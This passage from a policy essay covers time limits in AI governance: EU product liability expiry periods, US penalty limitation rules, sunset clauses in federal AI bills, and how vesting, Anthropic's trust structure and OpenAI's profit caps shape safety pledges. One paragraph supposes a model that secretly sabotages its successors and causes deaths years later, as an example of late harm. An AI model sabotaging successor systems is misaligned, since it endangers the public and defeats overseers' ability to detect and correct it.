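Frequent small updates create a different problem because, according to the European Union's recitals, updates that fall short of a substantial modification do not change the original expiry period. After eight years of such updates, a model might behave quite differently from the one first sold, yet a victim would have only two years left to sue. An AI system's continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification, and a new period then starts when the modification is actually made. It is not obvious how to date a change that happened gradually over several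 months.

Repair shops face similar uncertainty. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, asked for the German law to state explicitly that ordinary repairs do not count if the product's performance, purpose and risk profile stay the same.

In practice, new models may matter more than modified ones. Developers now release successors every few months, and a successor released under its own name would normally be a separate product with its own ten-year limit. But for harm caused by the older model, the limit still runs from that model's release. It is also unclear when a hosted model reaches the market for a particular customer. A car maker places each car on the market separately, whereas a developer runs one model for everybody, so a court would probably count from the first release, even for a customer who signed up years later.

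### A model sold in January 2027

Suppose a developer starts selling a model in the EU in January 2027. Households use it to run their heating, and hospitals use it to plan radiotherapy. A defect in the model causes harm that the victims notice only in 2039, when they also learn of the defect and who made the model. The table shows how long each victim has to sue under the directive, first if nobody modified the model, and then if the developer substantially modified it in June 2031 and the modified version caused the harm.

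| Harm noticed in 2039 | Never substantially modified | Substantially modified in June 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage: the heating system has slowly ruined a house's wiring | Right ended in January 2037 | Until June 2041 |
| Latent injury: a radiation overdose years earlier has caused cancer | Until 2042 (final cut-off January 2052) | Until June 2041 |
| Sudden injury: a flaw present for years causes an explosion in 2039 | Right ended in January 2037 | Until June 2041 |

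If nobody modified the model, the homeowner is out of time and the cancer patient is in the best position. The cancer's latency kept the patient from suing within ten years, so the 25-year cut-off applies and the patient gets the full three years from discovery. If the developer did modify the model, all three victims have only until June 2041, because the new ten-year period ends before their three years from discovery do. Oddly, the patient then has less time than if nobody had modified the model, because the cancer came to light while there was still time to sue and the 25-year exception therefore doesn't apply.

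The explosion is the most worrying case for AI safety. The longer period applies when an injury is slow to appear, and the recitals tie it to medical evidence about symptoms. A person hurt in an explosion knows about the injury at once, and the directive gives no extra time because the defect stayed hidden. Much of what AI safety researchers fear looks more like this explosion than like cancer. If a model secretly sabotaged its successors in 2027, a possibility raised in Anthropic's policy, and people died as a result in 2039, the ten years would probably have run out for their families, at least for any claim based on the 2027 model.

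The example also assumes that the member state has written the directive into its own law. A directive binds governments, and individuals generally cannot enforce one directly against a company. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with under four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this step. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany then passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on November 12, but parliament still had no government bill on December 4.

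In a country that misses the deadline, a court would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. If that failed, the victim might have a claim against the state for acting late. Such a claim is a poor substitute, but the delays will probably be short compared with the ten or 25 years that follow.

### Federal penalties after *Gabelli*

Public authorities, like victims, can run out of time to bring a claim. In the United States, an authority that wants to fine a company for breaking a federal law usually has five years from when the claim "first accrued", under 28 U.S.C. 2462. Congress can set a different period for a particular law but often does not.

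In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court considered whether the five-year period could start later if the government could not have known about the wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accused two managers of letting a favored investor trade on out-of-date prices in a mutual fund between 1999 and 2002. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the investor earned returns of up to 185% while long-term investors lost at least 24%. The SEC sued in April 2008, more than five years after the trading ended, and argued that the managers had concealed it.

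The Court ruled unanimously that the five-year period started when the fraud took place. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the discovery rule exists for ordinary people, who do not routinely look for evidence that someone has cheated them. The SEC's job is to look for fraud, and it can demand trading records and pay whistleblowers. He added that penalties punish rather than compensate, and that courts would struggle to decide what an agency with hundreds of employees "knew". The Court did not decide whether a defendant who takes further steps to hide a violation can rely on the time limit, because the SEC had dropped that argument.

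Roberts's first reason is much weaker for AI. Brokers and investment advisers must let the SEC inspect their records, but federal testing of AI models before release is still voluntary, and state authorities depend heavily on what developers publish or report, so an agency may be unable to detect a violation. If Congress creates penalties for frontier developers without setting a time limit, section 2462 will apply by default. If a developer then quietly skipped a required safety test in 2028, the government would have only until 2033 to seek a fine.

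Congress could instead adopt a rule like the one in a drug law the opinion cites, which gives the government six years to sue from when it knew or should have known the facts, but no more than ten years from the act. This would allow suits over many concealed violations and still give companies a fixed end date.

### How long do the states have?

Section 2462 does not apply to penalties under state law. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to set its own time limit, so each state's general rules probably apply. California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty (section 340). New York's equivalent allows three years (section 214 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules).

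If a developer secretly broke its framework just after one of SB 53's annual reviews, the one-year limit for penalizing that breach could expire before anyone had finished the next review. The attorney general could argue that the violation continued, or that each later false statement about compliance was a new violation with its own one-year limit. A single skipped test would be harder to present that way. The attorney general might also get four years by suing under California's unfair competition law, but the maximum penalty there is usually $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

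The one-year rule looks like an oversight. California gives its agencies five years from discovery to seek penalties under several hazardous waste laws, and secret breaches of an AI safety framework seem at least as hard to detect as violations of those laws.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create product liability rules for AI, including a federal claim for victims. The limitation period would be four years, with extra protection for minors, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. The Act would also cover lawsuits filed after enactment over earlier harm, which the firm thinks may be unfair to defendants. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, and contract terms waiving rights under the Act would be unenforceable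 (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*).

The contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a section headed "Period of limitations" but none on repose, and for late harm this omission may matter more than anything in the bill. Because the claim is for harm, the four-year limitation period would ordinarily not start until the harm occurred. Somebody hurt in 2039 by a model sold in 2027 could then sue, probably even in a state such as Tennessee, whose own law would have barred the claim in 2037. But if Congress does not pass the bill before the current session of Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

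### Will the records still exist?

New York has weakened the RAISE Act's record-keeping duty for developers since the legislature first passed the act. The amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows SB 53 instead. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. That is longer than the one or three years that the states probably have to seek penalties, but a victim may discover an injury after the five years have passed.

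The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. The ordinary cut-off in the Product Liability Directive is also ten years, but the cut-off for latent injuries is 25. In the example, the developer could lawfully have discarded its documents in January 2037, two years before the patient's cancer appeared. The AI Act's minimum retention period for automatic logs is only six months, so the record of what the model did during the patient's treatment may have been deleted long before 2037.

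The directive partly helps a claimant in this position. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes documents destroyed on schedule. The patient could also rely on a second presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but they would still have to show that a defect, or its link to the cancer, was likely.

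Keeping technical documentation for 25 years would close the gap, and storage is cheap. But detailed logs of patients' treatment are bulky and sensitive, so a shorter period may be justified for most of them.

### Should liability ever end?

Manufacturers argue that products age and safety standards rise, so a company should not be liable forever for a product that was acceptable when it was sold. The directive's recitals give much the same reason for the ten-year limit. Insurers add that they must set premiums today for claims that may arrive decades later. Asbestos claims on old policies, for example, helped bring Lloyd's of London close to ruin in the early 1990s. Open-ended AI risks are especially hard to price because AI has almost no claims history.

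American aviation provides the best-known evidence for repose. Annual deliveries of small aircraft by US manufacturers fell from nearly 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and the industry blamed lawsuits over old planes. In 1994 Congress barred most claims 18 years after delivery, and Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in the 1980s, soon started again. Fuel prices, a weak economy and the supply of good used aircraft had also hurt sales, so the law does not fully explain the recovery. The law also denied protection to manufacturers that had knowingly misled the aviation regulator about safety, an exception that the EU directive lacks.

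The argument about aging products applies less well to hosted AI. Cessna could not ground a plane it had sold 30 years earlier, but a developer can quickly withdraw an old model that it hosts. The argument is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The directive also already addresses the concern about judging manufacturers in hindsight. It excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defense.

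Insurers can also limit their exposure without a statute of repose. Many sell "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims filed while the policy is in force. The developer must then keep renewing its cover, and if it closes, a victim may find no insurer to pay the claim. Solving that funding problem does not require ending the victim's right to compensation.

People with latent injuries reply that a fixed cut-off can prevent them from ever suing. Hans Moor, a Swiss mechanic, worked with asbestos until 1978 and was diagnosed in 2004 with a cancer it causes. The Swiss courts held that the ten-year limit ran from his exposure, so his claim had expired long before he was ill. In *Howald Moor v. Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found that this had violated his right of access to a court. Switzerland later doubled the limit for personal injuries to 20 years. Neither that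 nor the directive's 25 years would have been long enough for Moor, who was diagnosed 26 years after he stopped working with asbestos.

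## What happens when an AI safety law has an end date?

A sunset clause sets the date when a law, or part of it, ends. It can end a duty for every company on the same day, whereas a statute of repose ends claims one at a time, as each product reaches its cut-off. Most of the safety rules in one of the main federal AI proposals of 2026 would have expired after three years.

### Expiry, repeal and what survives

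A legislature can repeal a law with no end date, but in Congress that normally takes a majority of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature. A sunset clause puts the same burden on the people who want to keep the law. Opponents of the law only have to prevent a vote, or wait while Congress is busy with something else.

A review clause is much milder than a sunset. It requires an official to examine a law by a certain date, and the law stays in force even if the review is late. A delayed start gives companies time to prepare before a duty applies. When a law has both a delayed start and a sunset, the duty applies for only part of the law's term, so a three-year law that allows a year for preparation binds companies for two years.

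After a temporary law expires, a company can normally still be held liable for violating it while it was in force. Under the old common law, violators often escaped liability because courts dropped pending prosecutions when the statute behind them ended. Congress changed this for repealed federal laws in 1871 and for temporary ones in 1944. Under the federal saving statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, the expiry of a temporary law does not "release or extinguish any penalty, forfeiture, or liability" already incurred, unless that law expressly provides otherwise.

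Suppose a three-year safety law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a developer skips a required audit in June 2029. The law ends on January 1, 2030, but the government can still seek a penalty until June 2034 under the usual five-year limit. The developer can skip its next audit in June 2030 without breaking any law.

The saving statute preserves less than it appears to, even for violations committed before the law expired. A court would have little basis for ordering a company to resume a duty that no longer exists, so a fine would probably be the only remedy left. The agency familiar with the case might have lost its power to demand documents. The statute covers only federal law, so the effect of a state law's expiry depends on that state's rules.

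### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill. It would have turned duties like those in California's SB 53 into federal law and required audits by licensed outside firms. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models, a restriction lawyers call preemption.

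The table shows which parts would have ended. The dates for the federal center and the transparency duties come from the draft, and the date for the audits comes from DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The dates for preemption and cybersecurity come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and the date for open-source software comes from an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

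| Part of the draft | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Statutory powers of CAISI, the federal AI evaluation body | 3 years after enactment |
| Published safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | 3 years |
| Commerce Department's power to write rules on those duties | 3 years, except for minor corrections |
| Audits by licensed outside firms | 3 years |
| Preemption of state laws on model development | 3 years |
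| Developers' duty to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models | 3 years |
| Protection of whistleblowers from retaliation | No end date listed |
| Law on sharing information about cyber threats | 2035 |

The whistleblower protections would have weakened anyway, because they covered people who reported violations of federal law on AI, and far fewer federal duties would have remained once the frameworks and audits expired.

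The main duties would also have applied for only a short time. If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, developers would have had until January 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and both duties would have ended two years later. CAISI's first annual report to Congress on safety incidents would also have been due on January 1, 2028. Congress would have had to decide during 2029 whether to keep the new system, and only the January 2029 report would have covered a full year of it by then.

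The five-year duty to keep the unredacted text of published documents was in the same section as the transparency duties, so it too would have ended after three years. If a developer had broken the law in 2029, the saving statute would have preserved the government's claim. But in 2030 the developer could have lawfully discarded the documents needed to prove that claim, unless it already expected a lawsuit.

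CAISI existed before the draft and could have continued without it, but with fewer powers and probably much less money. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Few experts would leave a well-paid job at an AI company for an agency that might lose its powers in three years.

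### Why limit preemption to three years?

Trahan's office said the end date on preemption would force Congress to "remain engaged on this issue" as technology and case law changed. Preempting state laws for only three years, and on a narrower subject, was also more politically plausible than an earlier proposal to ban state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that ban shrank from ten years to five during negotiations in 2025, before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

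The end date was a safeguard for people who valued the state laws. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, and the law can normally take effect again once the federal law blocking it ends. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that a Louisiana insolvency law took effect again when Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had suspended it. California would therefore probably not have needed to pass SB 53 again in 2030.

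In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still judged it harmful overall because it would also have blocked the stronger laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He also feared that Congress would leave a framework written in 2026 in place indefinitely, because federal laws are much harder to pass than state ones.

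That fear has a precedent in the federal ban on new state taxes on internet access, which Congress passed in 1998 for three years, extended several times, and made permanent in 2016. Internet companies had good reason to lobby for each extension. AI companies would have had a similar reason to seek longer preemption, but less reason to ask for another three years of audits. The draft ended both on the same date, which gave each side something to bargain with, but a later Congress could have renewed one without the other.

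### The FRONTIER Act drops the end date

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as a bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set no end date for the safety duties or for preemption. Preemption became permanent but narrower, covering only developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), this matches preemption to what the federal law itself would regulate. The sponsors also left out the whistleblower protections.

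In place of a sunset, the July text had review clauses. Every year, a Commerce Department official would review the rules on safety frameworks, and every two years, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. The official could raise those thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a dangerous model might one day take fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that bring a model under the law. Only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

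The delayed starts created a different problem because preemption had no delay and would apparently have taken effect on enactment, while developers had at least a year to publish their frameworks. For up to a year, states could not have enforced their own transparency rules, and no federal rules would have replaced them. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked Congress not to displace state laws before the federal replacements were ready.

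The largest developers would have had to undergo assessments by licensed outside experts, starting a year after the government first licensed an assessor who could take on a client. An administration that disliked the requirement could have delayed it indefinitely by licensing no assessors, leaving the public no better protected than if the requirement had expired.

The July text did put end dates on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then, under a final order, for 90. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, so keeping a model off the market for a year after the final order would take four renewals. Short terms make sense here because an order restricts one company based on evidence that may soon change. An official can also renew an order without waiting for Congress.

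Trahan has since revised the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws, but the new version also sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It was still a proposal on December 4. In six months, the sponsors had moved from temporary to permanent preemption, and then to leaving stronger state laws alone. That last change matters more for long-term commitments than the length of any sunset, because states could keep their own duties in force even if Congress later abandoned the federal ones.

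### Utah and the Risk Evaluation Act

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, required businesses to tell people in certain situations that they were dealing with generative AI. It also created a state office to study AI policy. The act was due to end on May 1, 2025. The legislature extended it to July 1, 2027, but narrowed the disclosure duty in the same session.

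The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a longer period. It would create a compulsory testing program for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and before then the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. Congress would therefore have several years of test results and a proposal before it had to decide whether to renew the program.

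### What happened when two security laws expired

Congress created a security program for chemical plants in 2006 because it feared that terrorists might attack the plants or steal from them. By 2023 the program covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Companies had to secure dangerous chemicals, and the government inspected their work and checked employees' names against a terrorist watch list. Congress had renewed the program repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months.

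In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. In the Senate, where a quick vote needed every senator's consent, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and the program expired on July 28. The government could no longer inspect the plants or require companies to follow their security plans. Many companies kept their fences and guards, but a new plant no longer had to report that it held dangerous chemicals. Two years later Congress had still not restored the program.

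The vote suggests that the program had very little organized opposition. It expired because one senator could delay the bill past the deadline. A permanent program would have survived the same objection. The special taxes that paid for cleaning up polluted land under the federal Superfund program also lapsed, in 1995, and were not reinstated for more than 25 years.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they warn each other, or the government, about cyber threats. It expired after ten years, on September 30, 2025, just as a budget dispute was shutting down the federal government. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only until January 30, 2026. The law then lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it to September 30, 2026.

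Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* attributes the failure to agree on a long renewal partly to political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Most companies wanted the protection, but a separate dispute kept getting in the way. An AI safety law could easily have the same problem if, for example, senators were angry with the agency that ran it.

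The 2015 law handled expiry better than most because a saving clause kept its protections in place for information that companies had shared before it ended. But companies had no such assurance about warnings they sent during the gap, when an attack might already have been under way.

### The odds of lasting thirty years

A three-year law needs nine renewals to last thirty years. If Congress has a 90% chance of renewing it each time, independent of earlier decisions, the law has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of lasting that long. With an 80% chance each time, this falls to about 13%. The table compares these results with those for the seven-year limit in the Risk Evaluation Act and the ten-year limit in the 2015 cybersecurity law.

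| Length of each term | Renewals needed to reach 30 years | Chance of survival at 90% per renewal | Chance of survival at 80% per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 7 years | 4 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 10 years | 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

To have even odds of lasting thirty years, a three-year law would need about a 93% chance at every renewal.

These figures are only illustrative, and real renewals are not independent. A law that Congress has renewed five times has probably gained supporters, and companies have paid to comply with it. Suppose that half of all temporary laws are so popular that Congress always renews them, and the other half have an 80% chance of renewal each time. The average chance at the first renewal is still 90%, but about 57% of the laws would last thirty years instead of 39%.

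*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. It found that a program was more likely to end when the party makeup of Congress had shifted away from what it was when the program was created. A safety law passed by one coalition could therefore face several renewal votes in a row in a hostile legislature.

The calculation also treats every lapse as final, although the cybersecurity law came back. It counts a weakened law as having survived, which would make Utah's law look more durable than it is. A permanent law may not last thirty years either, since a determined majority can repeal it.

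### Do sunsets help or hurt?

Supporters of sunset clauses argue that legislators know very little when they first regulate a new technology. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can act early and correct an overreaction once they have better information. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás argues that sunset clauses can help law keep up with innovation, provided someone evaluates the law before it expires.

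The learning argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects, because a rule written around today's models may be useless in three years, or may burden companies for no benefit. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, told Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". But Congress can require regular reviews and let an agency update the details without ending the duty itself, as the FRONTIER Act did for the contents of safety frameworks. The learning argument therefore supports a sunset only if legislators would otherwise ignore what they learn, though they often do.

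Compromise is a better reason to give a law an end date. In *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), Fagan and Bilgel studied bills from the 2007–2008 Congress and found that an end date made a bill more likely to pass. They tried to correct for sponsors choosing which bills get one. That correction is difficult, and one Congress is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a doubtful legislator gives up less by voting for a temporary law. A three-year AI safety law may be well worth having if the realistic alternative is no law at all, especially if the most dangerous period comes soon.

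The law professor Rebecca Kysar is more skeptical. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of temporary tax provisions, she argues that each deadline gives legislators another chance to collect support from groups that want an extension. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argues more broadly against the routine use of temporary laws. The lobbying would differ somewhat for AI safety, because companies that benefit from a tax break lobby to renew it, while many companies bound by a safety duty would prefer it to end. The public benefits from the duty, but few people will organize every three years to prevent a harm that may be decades away.

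The companies would probably disagree about renewal. A large developer that has already built its compliance department might support it, particularly if the rules burden smaller rivals or block stricter state laws. But it would probably want to keep the duties it already meets and weaken the rest. The Cato Institute, which generally favors light regulation, worried that the June draft would leave a complex system of governance to "volatile political winds".

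On balance, a sunset clause is a poor way to keep a long-term safety duty up to date, though it may be an acceptable compromise to get one passed. Congress would do better to put an end date on preemption and make the safety duties permanent. Companies that wanted preemption to continue would then have to win the renewal votes.

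## How do vesting schedules and dated financial rights affect a safety pledge?

Companies write dates into share grants, charters and investment deals. These dates can weaken a safety pledge even when the documents contain nothing about safety, because they affect which employees could lose money by speaking up, who controls the board in a given year, and how much investors can gain if a risky strategy succeeds.

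Under cliff vesting, the holder of a conditional right gets nothing until a set date and then a large block at once. Under graded vesting, the holder gets regular portions over time. Milestone vesting depends on an event, such as a funding round or a stock market listing. Technology companies have often spread a share grant over four years, with a cliff at the end of the first year and monthly portions after that.

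Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4.8 million on those terms. If she leaves after 11 months, she gets nothing. After 12 months she owns $1.2 million, and another $100,000 vests every month. If she discovers in month ten that her employer is skipping safety tests, she has a strong reason to keep quiet for two months. By month 30 she owns $3 million, but would still lose $1.8 million if she resigned or the company fired her. Companies use vesting to keep their staff, but it also gives staff a reason to stay silent about safety problems.

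### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms put vested equity at risk too. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by Willison (2024), reported that the exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity. In month 30, the engineer would have been risking the $3 million that had already vested as well as the $1.8 million that had not. Piper later reported that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign.

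Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. But the threat could work without being carried out, because an employee with a week to decide could not know that OpenAI would never use the clause. Few people would follow Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 and refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

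On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A LessWrong commenter in *OpenAI fallout* doubted that everyone had received the message, and pointed out that people still under the agreement could not say so.

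Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell, since employees can usually do so only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI had allowed some former employees to sell less stock than current ones, but said in June 2024 that it would treat both groups alike. California's SB 53 now protects safety staff who report serious risks to the authorities, but it does not cover criticism in the press.

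Vesting has become faster. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so an engineer ten months into the job would no longer have to wait for it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted new staff to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before their first shares vested. OpenAI was also competing for recruits with xAI, which had made a similar change. Google and Meta pay staff in listed shares that generally start vesting within months, and employees can sell them outside certain blackout periods. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, although insiders usually can't sell for up to six months after a new listing. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that the company was thinking of departing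 from normal practice.

Shares can also turn employees against a cautious board. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*). They were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many had other reasons to support Altman, including loyalty. But people with large unsold stakes lose money if a board puts safety ahead of growth. This matters at Anthropic because its employees now have a vote on one of its directors.

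### When did Anthropic's Trust gain control?

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust power over the board in stages. The Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explained that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each step depended on the passage of time or on how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* promised the Trust a majority within four years, and argued that a young company works best with simple governance and that a gradual start would leave room to correct mistakes.

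The board has since grown to seven members, and the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause that same month. The Trust did not fill its fourth seat until April, so its appointees were not yet a majority when the company made this change, the most important to its safety policy.

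The directors chosen by the Trust then held a majority for only a few weeks. One of the four resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive normally breaking ties. The board still had a vacancy in late October. The Trust's right to appoint a majority protects a safety pledge only while the trustees use it.

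The Trust has also had vacancies. One trustee left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees would be more clearly independent if they had to wait a few years before taking a job at the company they oversee.

### How can others overrule the Trust?

The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the Trust's powers:

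- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe" and made the required supermajority larger as the Trust gained power. Neither the company nor its lawyers gave the percentages in their 2023 accounts.

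The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the failsafe makes the arrangement workable. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. The ice cream company's independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect a social mission, and in 2021 they ended sales in Israeli-controlled territories. Unilever lost billions in market value, overrode the directors, and gave an Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. Fried argues that OpenAI's board similarly damaged its own cause in 2023, because Altman returned and the directors most concerned about safety left. He told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will push for safety but "can't go too far".

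That may be good advice for ordinary disputes. But the Trust exists mainly for extreme cases, when caution might cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars and a supermajority would be easiest to assemble.

With Anthropic's listing, its seven founders now jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and controls the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, and Amazon's and Google's large stakes carry no general vote. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees agree.

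The company's employees can also affect the Trust's majority directly. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a board committee may refuse the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the decision to an employee vote. If the committee and the employees both opposed the Trust, it would have freely chosen only three of the seven directors.

The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share ends once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors. On paper, the Trust could outlast its creators, but by then it would face investors who had never promised to put safety first.

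### A profit cap that grows 20% a year

In 2019, OpenAI capped investors' returns, which left the nonprofit a share of any profits above the caps. Such a cap weakens the incentive to take large risks, because investors who have reached it gain nothing from further profits.

According to the January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft's returns on its investments in OpenAI were capped. Microsoft could take out up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it agreed to invest in 2019, and up to $12 billion on the $2 billion it invested in 2021. The cap on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023 started at $60 billion and rose 20% a year from January 2025. At that rate, it would double about every 3.8 years.

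| After the increase in January | Number of increases | Cap on the 2023 investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | $72 billion |
| 2029 | 5 | $149 billion |
| 2034 | 10 | $372 billion |
| 2039 | 15 | $924 billion |

The table assumes that Microsoft took no money out and that nobody changed the terms. The $10 billion would have had to grow about 33% a year for 16 years to reach the cap in January 2039. The wording of the 2023 deal kept the caps, contrary to Musk's complaint, but a cap that rises this fast may never limit anyone's returns.

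The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps. Every holder now owns ordinary stock, with 26% held by the nonprofit (renamed the OpenAI Foundation), roughly 27% by Microsoft, and 47% by employees and other investors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft's new stake was worth about $135 billion, more than the $104 billion total it could have received under that year's caps on its 2019, 2021 and 2023 investments.

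The nonprofit gave up a claim that would have paid only in a very good outcome and received a stake that pays in most outcomes. Suppose the investors' caps had totaled $1 trillion, with everything above that going to the nonprofit, and that its 26% stake never shrank. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps but would get $1.3 trillion as a shareholder. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would get $260 billion as a shareholder. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion.

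Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. His case depends on how likely the largest payouts are. The effect on investors matters more for safety, because the caps on their returns would have applied if AI became overwhelmingly profitable, which is also when a company would be most tempted to ignore a safety pledge. The Foundation still controls the for-profit company's board, but the caps no longer limit what investors can earn.

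Dated payments can put similar pressure on a company. According to Zinner, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic must pay whether or not it is releasing new models, so a long pause would be expensive. The roughly $117 billion it raised in November makes a pause easier, but would cover less than two years of these payments if later bills are as large.

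### The Foundation's warrant

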